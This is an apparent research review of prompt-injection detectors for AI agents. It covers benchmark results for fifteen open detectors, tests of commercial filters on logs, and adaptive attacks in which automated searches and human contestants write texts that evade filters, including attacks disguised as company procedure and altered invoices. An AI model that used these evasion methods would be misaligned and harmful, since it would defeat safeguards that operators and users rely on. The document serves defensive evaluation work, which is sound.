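A supplier sees far more attacks than any one customer. A small company may lose a contract to the first serious injection it encounters, whereas Anthropic scans requests from everyone who uses the official tool and can use an attack on one customer to train a classifier that protects the rest. Privacy arrangements limit this advantage. Screenshots are stored in the operator's environment, and Anthropic processes them in real time. Customers can also use the tool under agreements that Anthropic will not retain their data, in which case it can scan an attack but presumably cannot keep the screenshot for study.

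Anthropic can also update the classifiers on its own servers, with no work for customers. An operator that has downloaded a detector must notice, test and install each new version. Because the classifiers are on by default, they also protect operators who would never have installed a filter, much as better defaults helped against SQL injection.

On the other hand, Anthropic knows no better than Amazon what is normal for each operator, such as whether a company's suppliers ask for bank details through a web form every January. The operator could write a rule for that in an afternoon, but it cannot add the rule to Anthropic's classifiers or set a stricter threshold for a website it considers risky. If false alarms become a nuisance, it can only ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off.

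A shared filter also fails for everyone at once. An attacker can open an account, build an agent with the official tool and test attacks against the same classifiers that protect every other customer. Once a text gets past them, the attacker can reuse it against all of those customers until Anthropic notices. Anthropic's staff might spot the testing because it passes through the company's servers, unlike testing against a downloaded detector. Letting operators choose their own filters wouldn't guarantee variety, because many of them would probably install the same popular detector.

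Anthropic runs this filter but does not accept responsibility for what the agent does. It tells users of Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" taken on their behalf, including purchases and messages, even though Anthropic supplies the model, the filter and the extension. Operators of the computer-use tool have more control than those users because they write the software that carries out the actions.

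Operators can add a second filter, using their own rules or detector, because each screenshot passes through their software before it reaches Anthropic. If each filter missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. In practice the misses will overlap, since an injection that reads like ordinary business mail is hard for any detector to catch. A rule based on the operator's own records, such as a list of its suppliers' real addresses, would have the least overlap with the misses of Anthropic's classifiers because it uses information that Anthropic does not have.

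## Fifteen detectors tested inside agents

An operator that wants its own filter, either behind Anthropic's classifiers or as the only check on tool output, can download a detector for free. Many come with high scores on a benchmark, a published set of test cases for comparing systems. In October 2026, Liu found that those scores are poor predictors of how a detector behaves inside an agent.

Liu tested fifteen detectors, starting with the most downloaded ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and adding several released in 2026 for agents. All are small, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so running them on every tool output takes little compute. Liu used two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as judges. Liu left out two other detectors because both flagged every harmless sample of software documentation. One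 of them also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

### Tool outputs with known labels

Scoring a detector requires texts known to be harmless and texts known to contain an injection. Recordings of a working agent are hard to use for this because the model may call different tools on each run and never open the planted message, so Liu left the model out.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace for testing agents. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, each with the correct sequence of tool calls. Liu's program made those calls directly and recorded the 339 outputs the tools returned. The simulated data contained no attacks, so every flag on these outputs was a false alarm.

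Liu then put an attack text everywhere the simulation lets an outsider write, such as the description of a calendar event, and repeated the calls. Liu labelled an output injected if it differed from the one in the clean run and harmless if it was identical.

Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attack text. But AgentDojo inserts line breaks into long text when it formats a tool's output, so the search missed every copy of one common attack and labelled those outputs harmless. A detector that caught them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

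The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in place for an attacker to insert text, so Liu added attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could control.

BIPIA, the third benchmark, involves no tool calls. It consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, some with attacks inserted. Its emails look like ordinary emails, whereas an agent's mail tool might return the same message as a record with labelled fields for the sender, date and body, a difference that turned out to matter a great deal.

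### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

Liu set each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The first three columns of figures below give the share of injected texts that each detector caught at these thresholds. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the detector would stop at its default threshold, counting a task as stopped if the detector flags any of its tool outputs.

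| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
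| Llama judge (8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | not reported |
| Qwen judge (7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | not reported |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA but nearly the worst on AgentDojo. An operator that chose it for its BIPIA score would get a filter that missed about 98 of every 100 AgentDojo injections at this threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has no standout score on any single benchmark, but it catches more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs has the highest score on both agent benchmarks.

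Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the detectors identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so a detector that beats another on BIPIA has about an even chance of also beating it on AgentDojo. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which puts the equivalent chance at about 64%, though with only fifteen detectors even this could be luck.

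At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Some of those harmless outputs score as high as the attacks, so a threshold that lets them through lets the attacks through too. This is why PIGuard's figure is only 2.1%.

The AgentDojo figures at the 1% false-alarm limit rest on very few texts. Liu used three attack wordings and counted the unaffected outputs again for each, so the 585 harmless outputs in this test are 195 outputs counted three times. A 1% limit allows only one or two false alarms among the 195, so a couple of unlucky scores can move the threshold a long way. The Llama judge's 55.3%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's interval runs only from 0 to 4.4%, so a few unlucky scores don't explain its poor result.

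Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, which makes the detectors look better than they would in real use, where an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. *PVDetector* (2026), which studies a different detection method, came closer to real use by setting its threshold on 100 randomly chosen harmless requests and measuring performance on the rest. But with only 100 samples, a 1% limit depends on a single request.

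### What the training data explains

Only two of the detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, have training data public enough to audit. Liu searched that data for benchmark text and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training set, including emails and tables with attacks already inserted.

BIPIA's attacks are split into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half but none from the test half. Liu's main results use only the test half, so PIGuard's 95.1% detection rate did not come from memorising those attacks. Including the training half in the evaluation raised the rate only to 97.9%. However, PIGuard was trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks of the same style in the same positions.

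In a second comparison, training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of inside a tool's output. When Liu hid InjecAgent's attacks in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with attacks it wasn't trained on.

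Horizon-Labs's developers, by contrast, had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, though Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the data searched. Prismor's uneven results fit the same explanation. Its training data consisted of prompts, and it caught most of AgentDojo's attacks, which resemble typed prompts because they address the model openly and tell it to disregard its earlier instructions. It caught few of the attacks in product names.

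Liu concludes from this that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. The comparison using InjecAgent is good evidence for that. The remaining evidence is a pattern across a handful of products that also differ in size, age and design, and some of them fit the pattern poorly. Sheltron caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo injections, although its developers say they trained it on agent inputs. Prompt Guard 2 did well on both agent benchmarks, with no mention of such training in its documentation. Training one detector several times, each time with the same attacks placed in a different form of input, would test the conclusion better.

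*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) came closer to such a test. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, assembled 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained classifiers on the activations of several language models. Fomin held back one whole dataset at a time, so that the test examples came from a source not used in training. Researchers usually hold back some examples from each dataset instead.

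A classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with whole datasets held back. AUC is the chance that a random attack receives a higher score than a random harmless text, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label a text correctly by recognising its source. If every message from one company's email archive is harmless, for example, the classifier can learn to recognise the archive. When Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a text came from, it was right 96.6% of the time. A detector's high score may therefore partly reflect how well it recognises sources, and an operator's own mailbox is not one of the sources it was trained on.

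### Harmless outputs that stop a task

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard gives this record the maximum score of 1.00, so a system that stops at every flag would never pay the bill.

At their default thresholds, the fifteen detectors ranged from raising no false alarms to flagging almost everything. Horizon-Labs and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them and ProtectAI v2 30.1%. JasperLS, a detector from 2023, flagged 78.5% and would have stopped 97.9% of the tasks.

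False alarm rates on ordinary prose are a poor guide to false alarm rates inside agents. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. A detector that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Operators can count false alarms on their own agent's harmless outputs without needing any attacks.

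Many false alarms come from how the text is formatted or labelled. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% while its detection rate barely changed. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they don't make a weak detector effective. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could also exempt tools whose output no outsider can influence, such as the one that confirms a new password.

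Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar sensitivity in detectors they trained themselves. Their best detector scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Yet it flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections, and 38% of their full set of such prompts. When they put some of these prompts into other formats, including one that imitates tool output, the rate rose to 81%. They chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so most operators should expect far fewer. But a security company's agent may get this kind of traffic. No threshold they tried brought false alarms on the public prompts below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher.

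Liu replayed correct tool calls and counted how many tasks a flag would stop. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran complete agents on 60 harder tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, like a request to log in before paying. With no attack, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a detector, 10% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI v2. Three of the researchers also helped create PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

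Without attacks, the agent's performance stayed at 60% with Prompt Guard 2, but the detector reduced the attack success rate only from 38% to 27%. Under attack, the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56% to 21%, because whenever the detector flagged a tool output, the system discarded all of it, including the information the user needed. An attacker who can't take over an agent protected this way may still be able to stop it from working.

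Li and colleagues used realistic web code and inboxes, whereas both of Liu's agent benchmarks return tidy records from invented databases. Real tool output is messier, and formatting alone can multiply false alarms, so an operator's numbers will probably differ from Liu's. Liu expects the comparisons that held on both benchmarks, such as which detectors flag too much, to hold on real tool output too.

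### How false alarms add up

Suppose an operator installs Horizon-Labs with its threshold set for 1% false alarms, and the agent reads 10,000 tool outputs in a month, of which 10 contain an injection. The attack frequency is invented, because nobody publishes a reliable figure for ordinary companies. At its AgentDojo detection rate of 82.2%, the detector catches about 8 injections and misses about 2. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless outputs, or about 100, so about 1 in 13 of its flags marks a real injection.

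In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of outputs that contain an injection, the share of flags that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The result depends heavily on *p*. With 100 injected outputs instead of 10, about 45% of the flags would be real, and with one, fewer than 1% would be. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. On AgentDojo, Liu measured 73.1% detection and 20% false alarms for PIGuard at its default threshold. At those rates, PIGuard would catch 7 of the 10 injections and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 270 would be a real attack, and staff would probably soon stop checking them.

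Users are affected by how often false alarms stop a task. The earlier calculation for 20 messages extends to tasks of any length. If a task has *n* harmless tool outputs, each with an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of a stop is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Tool outputs in the task | Stopped at 0.1% false alarms | Stopped at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (AgentDojo average) | 0.3% | 3.5% |
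| 7.1 (AgentDyn average) | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 18 (longest chain in AgentDojo) | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| 100 (invented long task) | 9.5% | 63.4% |

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which is only roughly true. For PIGuard, which flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, it predicts that about 71% of tasks of average length would stop, but Liu measured 59.8%. Tasks vary in length, and false alarms tend to cluster, since a tool that triggers one will often trigger another. The formula is still useful as a warning about long tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of harmless τ-bench outputs at its default threshold, a very good result among these detectors, but at that rate about half of all tasks with 100 outputs would stop at least once.

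How much a flag disrupts an agent's work depends on the response. Stopping the task disrupts it most, and dropping the flagged output can be nearly as bad if the task needed it. Anthropic has the model check a flagged instruction instead, which avoids both problems.

### Attacks that nearly every detector misses

All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks that change the answer to the user's own question (task-relevant) and attacks that make the model do an unrelated but harmless job (task-irrelevant). Only PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught most of the task-irrelevant attacks (93%). The first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

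An operator might accept these misses, because an assistant that does a stranger's unrelated task causes annoyance and a little expense. Attacks that change the agent's answer can do more damage. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel. The agent uses only the tools it needs, and the user gets a plausible answer. Sheltron caught 87% of BIPIA's attacks on the answer, but only 16% of one group of attacks on code. No detector without BIPIA training did well on every group.

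The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of the two groups of code attacks but only 1% of the attacks on the answer. Liu asked it about actions or tasks that the user hadn't requested, and a changed answer to the user's own question arguably is neither. Liu didn't try other questions, so the judge might catch more of these attacks with a better one.

Larger judges can do much better, at least on AgentDojo. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used several OpenAI models to find and remove injected text before the agent read the rest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each missed fewer than 1% of injections and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless outputs. The older GPT-3.5 missed 16% of injections and flagged 11% of harmless outputs. They also tested ProtectAI's detector, which flagged 28% of harmless outputs, close to the 30% that Liu found with a different procedure.

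Removing only the injected text also avoids much of the damage that Li and colleagues saw when a system discarded whole outputs. With o4-mini as the judge, the agent completed 76% of its tasks under attack, compared with 64% with no defence. However, the operator has to pay for an extra call to a large model for every tool output. An excellent score on AgentDojo also calls for the same caution as PIGuard's score on BIPIA, because the judge could have seen the benchmark in training. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 for this and considered it unlikely. Liu's Llama judge can't have seen AgentDojo, which appeared six months after the model's training data ends. But AgentDojo contains no attacks on the answer, so we can't tell from these scores whether a larger judge would catch them.

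Liu's attacks were also static, so all these detection rates are upper limits. Sheltron's developers tell users in its documentation to enforce permissions at the point where the agent acts, regardless of the detector's result.

### Mozilla.ai's favourable verdict on PIGuard

Liu re-examined a comparison by Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the Mozilla Foundation. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), Mozilla.ai ran seven families of open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. It found that only PIGuard did well on both, catching 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks. Washington University in St. Louis, where part of the PIGuard team works, publicised the result in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*.

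These detection rates agree with Liu's, but the test has a problem with its harmless examples. BIPIA's download contained only attacks, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless chat prompts from another dataset. All of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts came inside an email or a table, so a detector that flagged every email and table would have scored very well.

PIGuard also flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless examples in the email test, although Mozilla.ai described it as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. Its precision on that test was 0.79. With 11,250 attacks and 96% detection, that works out at about 2,900 harmless chat prompts flagged. The figures for tables give the same share.

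This is hard to see from its F1 scores because attacks made up half of the email test and two-thirds of the table test. On the tables, a detector that flagged every text would score 0.80. PIGuard scored 0.91, and a detector from the company Deepset, which Liu left out because it flagged every documentation sample, scored 0.87.

Mozilla.ai's own results already suggested that detectors' rankings don't carry over from one kind of input to another. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails, with the best F1 score of any detector, but only 2% of those in tables. *PIGuard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, lists only a prompt as the detector's expected input, which fits a chat message better than a tool's output. Mozilla.ai acknowledged that none of the detectors had been built for the risks inside agents. Its conclusion that PIGuard "performed admirably" holds for BIPIA, but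 an operator couldn't use it to predict how PIGuard would treat a password confirmation.

### Tests of commercial filters

Liu tested only models that anyone can download or request, not the closed filters that cloud companies sell. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters built into several platforms and found large differences in effectiveness. Harmless requests to review code were especially likely to trigger the filters. These tests used prompts, so they don't show how the filters handle tool output.

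*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested filters directly on tool output. The agent investigates faults in cloud software by reading logs, the records that programs keep of errors and other events. An outsider can often write to a log, because an application that fails on someone's input may copy that input into the error message. Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic logs, error reports and similar records, then sent what the agent read to each filter.

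| Filter | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open detector | 1 of 32 |
| Amazon Bedrock's guardrail | did not inspect tool results |

Every filter caught the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log text. Liu similarly found, with PIGuard and InjecAgent, that the text around an attack mattered more than the attack's wording. Amazon's result is missing because of the gap in its guardrails described earlier.

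Shah wrote all 32 attacks by hand and tested only one kind of agent, so the results can't be used as a general detection rate for any of these products. Shah works at Amazon, which competes with Microsoft and Google, but did the study independently of that job. Still, a filter with even a 50% chance of catching each attack would almost never miss 31 of 32.

Shah reported the missed attacks through Google's reward programme for finding security flaws. Google replied that bypasses of safety guardrails in its AI products were out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Outside researchers therefore have no financial reason to tell Google about attacks that Model Armor misses, and operators that rely on the filter may have to find those attacks themselves.

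## Four detectors against attackers who adapt

Liu and Shah chose their attack texts before testing and, unlike a determined attacker, did not rewrite the ones that failed. Nasr and colleagues let attackers revise their texts to get past twelve defences, including four detectors: Protect AI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. They published the study in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026. Several of them work at Google, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic.

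### An automated search for texts that work

The detector tests used 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, from AgentDojo's simulated office, travel service and Slack workspace. For each pairing, a language model proposed a batch of candidate texts. A program placed each one in a tool's output, ran the agent with the detector switched on, and recorded what the agent did. A second model then rated each candidate from 1 to 10 to show which failures had come close. The first model used a selection of earlier candidates, with their ratings and the detector's scores, to write new ones. The program kept some candidates because they were unusual, so that the search wouldn't settle too early on one approach. The search stopped if it had not succeeded after 800 runs of the defended agent.

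In the results table, "Static" refers to AgentDojo's standard attack. The median number of tries covers only scenarios where the search succeeded. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Detector | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
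|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 90% or more of the scenarios against three of the detectors and in 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard had blocked every static attack, so an operator who tested only those attacks would have had no warning of this weakness. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely lowered the success rate of even the static attacks.

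The detectors slowed the attacker down, raising the median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector, since the search failed in a quarter of the scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no filter. The search succeeded more often on that model with Protect AI's detector (81%), but probably not because the detector helped the attacker. Nasr and colleagues left out some of the attacker's goals for this detector, because it wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and deleted it. They also report that the search varies a good deal from run to run.

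PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage at a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. Liu's results support that doubt: PIGuard caught about 2% of AgentDojo's injections when Liu limited its false-alarm rate to 1%.

### Attacks that read like office procedure

Nasr and colleagues say the detectors failed because many of the successful texts contain nothing obviously harmful and don't openly try to override the user. These texts read like notes about company procedure, and a detector that receives only the note cannot check whether the procedure exists.

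Suppose 3% of an office's harmless messages contain a genuine request of this sort, such as to send every signed contract to an outside archive. A detector strict enough to flag all of these requests would also catch the disguised attacks, but its false-alarm rate would be at least 3%. At a 3% rate, if false alarms were independent, about 46% of tasks that involve reading 20 harmless messages would trigger at least one. A looser threshold would miss the attacks.

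### A competition with more than 500 people

The researchers also offered $20,000 in prizes to people who could hijack the same kind of agent, and more than 500 took part. Each participant saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, entered text, watched the agent reason and call its tools, and learned whether the attack had worked. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be running.

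People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios, which covered all the defences tested on AgentDojo. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people tried some of these scenarios, and a single success by anyone counted for the whole group. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's 100% success rate therefore overstates the risk to a company from one human attacker.

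The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran behind Prompt Guard, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without the detector. Prompt Guard probably didn't make the agent easier to attack, because there are other possible explanations for the higher rate. The prizes rewarded short texts, so people kept resubmitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked, and different people may have put different amounts of effort into the two challenges. On GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% of submissions succeeded with or without Prompt Guard.

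### Would a real attacker do this?

The automated attacker could see the detector's confidence score and the agent's behaviour, and could try 800 times, advantages that a stranger emailing an office lacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that such results show whether someone can break a defence in principle, but are less useful to an operator judging its practical value.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, as is usual in computer security, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails as soon as the information gets out. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day on a rented cluster is enough to beat it. Three of the detectors can be downloaded, so anyone who runs a copy can see its confidence score anyway.

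The limit of 800 tries also mattered less than it might seem. Half of the successes on Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 21 to 46 tries, depending on the detector, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The human participants got through without ever seeing a detector's score, although they could watch the agent's reasoning, which an outsider usually can't.

Attackers also don't need much expertise. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes using coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the code of three published defences and write tailored attacks. These raised success rates by as much as 50–60%. None of the three defences was among the four detectors here, but the same method should work on any defence with public code.

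Access to the agent's model is a more serious obstacle. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5. When their automated search for attacks queried GPT-5 directly, about 5% of attempts succeeded, with no detector in place. Anyone can rent GPT-5, so an attacker can practise on the model. But a particular company's system prompt, tools and thresholds are usually private, and practising on its live agent leaves traces in the logs.

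None of these experiments measures how often criminals put in this much effort, and the available evidence on that is thin. TinyFish's *the wrong layer* reports second-hand that Google's threat intelligence team considered past injection attempts unsophisticated, partly because hijacked agents were too unreliable to be worth much. The team expects more capable agents to make attacks more profitable.

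### A cheaper attacker with less information

Ma and colleagues built their benchmark around an attacker with fewer advantages. This attacker does not know which defence is running or what the user will ask, and sees only how many times a text succeeded. It starts from known attacks and writes one new text in each of six rounds. Every text has to work across several user requests, because someone who plants an instruction in a hotel review cannot choose who reads it.

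They tested ten defences on 389 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, taken from AgentDojo's bank, Slack workspace and travel service. PIGuard checked each tool output sentence by sentence and deleted what it flagged. It stopped every static attack, as in the earlier study, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4o mini.

That was still well below the 52.4% without a defence, so PIGuard prevented nearly half of the adaptive attacks on this model. But GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and results on newer models look quite different.

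| Agent's model | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, no defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, PIGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% | 63.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 47.4% |
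| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 47.4% |

On Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by one percentage point and reduced the ordinary work the agent completed by about 23 points. When a model already resists most injections, a detector can stop few additional attacks but still raises as many false alarms. Few operators would accept that tradeoff. Prompt Guard barely reduced ordinary work on any of the five models, but on GPT-4o mini it lowered the adaptive attacker's success rate only from 52.4% to 49.4%.

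One of the successful attacks shows why deleting suspicious sentences is not enough. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the attacker had changed the bill's payment details. Nothing in the altered bill read as an instruction to an AI system, so PIGuard passed it unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported that the bill was settled. This is a form of invoice fraud, which also works on people.

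Ma and colleagues found that attacks like this succeed more often when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, the attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure is based on only 24 cases, but the pattern was the same for most of the other filters and models. An operator can apply this finding without changing its detector, for example by having users name the payee themselves.

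The benchmark also allowed a direct test of the objection to Nasr and colleagues' method. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker had begun to write texts that evaded the detector but no longer worked on the agent. Doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised the rate only to 30.8%.

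So seeing the score is not enough to explain the high success rates in the earlier study. The attacker's resources surely matter too. With PIGuard in place, the 800-try search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71% of scenarios, while the six-round attacker succeeded against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 4.6% of cases. The tests differ in their tasks and in how they apply the detector, but the number of tries and the earlier attacker's freedom to write for one known user request probably explain much of the gap.

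Among the ten defences, those that restrict the agent's actions generally held up best. Attacks against CaMeL, the most effective, succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases on any model, but CaMeL also blocked much ordinary work. ROPE, which also did well, comes partly from the same researchers, as does PIGuard.

### Current models under attack

Models have improved considerably since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests, and so have automated attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen AI agents search for attack texts that worked. The agents shared notes, could see one another's best attempts, and had up to 320 tries per scenario.

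With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm broke Argon itself in 34% of 100 scenarios. It broke the other six models, including three Gemini Flash versions and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in 90–99%. Within the first 150 tries, it broke Argon in 13% of scenarios, while attackers built on the weaker Flash models didn't break Argon at all, so Argon's resistance depends heavily on which model is attacking.

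These rates are not directly comparable with the ones above. The attacker was trying to trigger a random and mostly harmless tool call, such as recording someone's pulse during a tutoring task, and a model might make that call even if it would refuse to transfer money. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the filters that Google runs outside the Gemini models, so the main results don't measure how well detectors work.

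A smaller experiment tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with the filters on, as customers get it through Google's cloud service, using the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios as Nasr and colleagues. A version of the new attacker, running on GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 tries. In the older study, attacks on Model Armor and Gemini 2.5 Pro together had succeeded in roughly 45% of scenarios after 22 tries. The defended system has clearly become harder to attack by these methods, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the filter and how much from the model. A stronger attacker with more tries would presumably have done better.

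Other recent tests confirm that a single try reveals little. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave an AI attacker 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks worked in the first round, but 8.3–19.0% had worked by the end. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but their weak points differed. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. An operator that switches models may therefore need to repeat its tests, even if the new model's overall rate is just as low.

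### What a detector is still worth

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors easy to deploy and useful for stopping "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", as one limited part of a wider defence. They do not tell operators to remove their detectors.

A detector's usefulness depends on who is attacking, so an operator's estimate of its own attackers matters more here than any benchmark. Suppose an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro receives 100 injections a month, and PIGuard performs as it did in the tests. If 99 of the attackers copy an old text and one adapts, the detector reduces the expected number of successful attacks from about 31 to 0.7. If half of them adapt, it reduces the number only from 65 to about 36. The attackers are invented and the model is an older one, but the example shows why two informed people can accept the same test results and still disagree about detectors.

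### Adding more detectors

Nasr and colleagues reject combining filters as a solution, although one detector might catch an attack that another misses. They report that their attacks got past combinations as well. However, their tables list each defence only on its own, so they don't show how much harder the combinations were to beat.

*DefenseComposer* (2026) reports a test of paired defences against attacks aimed at one defence in each pair. The attacks succeeded in 3 of 130 runs, compared with 10 of 130 with no defence. The pairs may well have helped, but the numbers are small, the undefended agent was already hard to attack, and the comparison doesn't show how much each defence contributed.

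Stacking safeguards works to the extent that they fail on different inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines this for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Four of the seven safeguards left the model's response to nearly every attack unchanged, so installing all four would have added almost no protection. A single guard model cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of attempts by a different attack that used a thirtieth of the budget.

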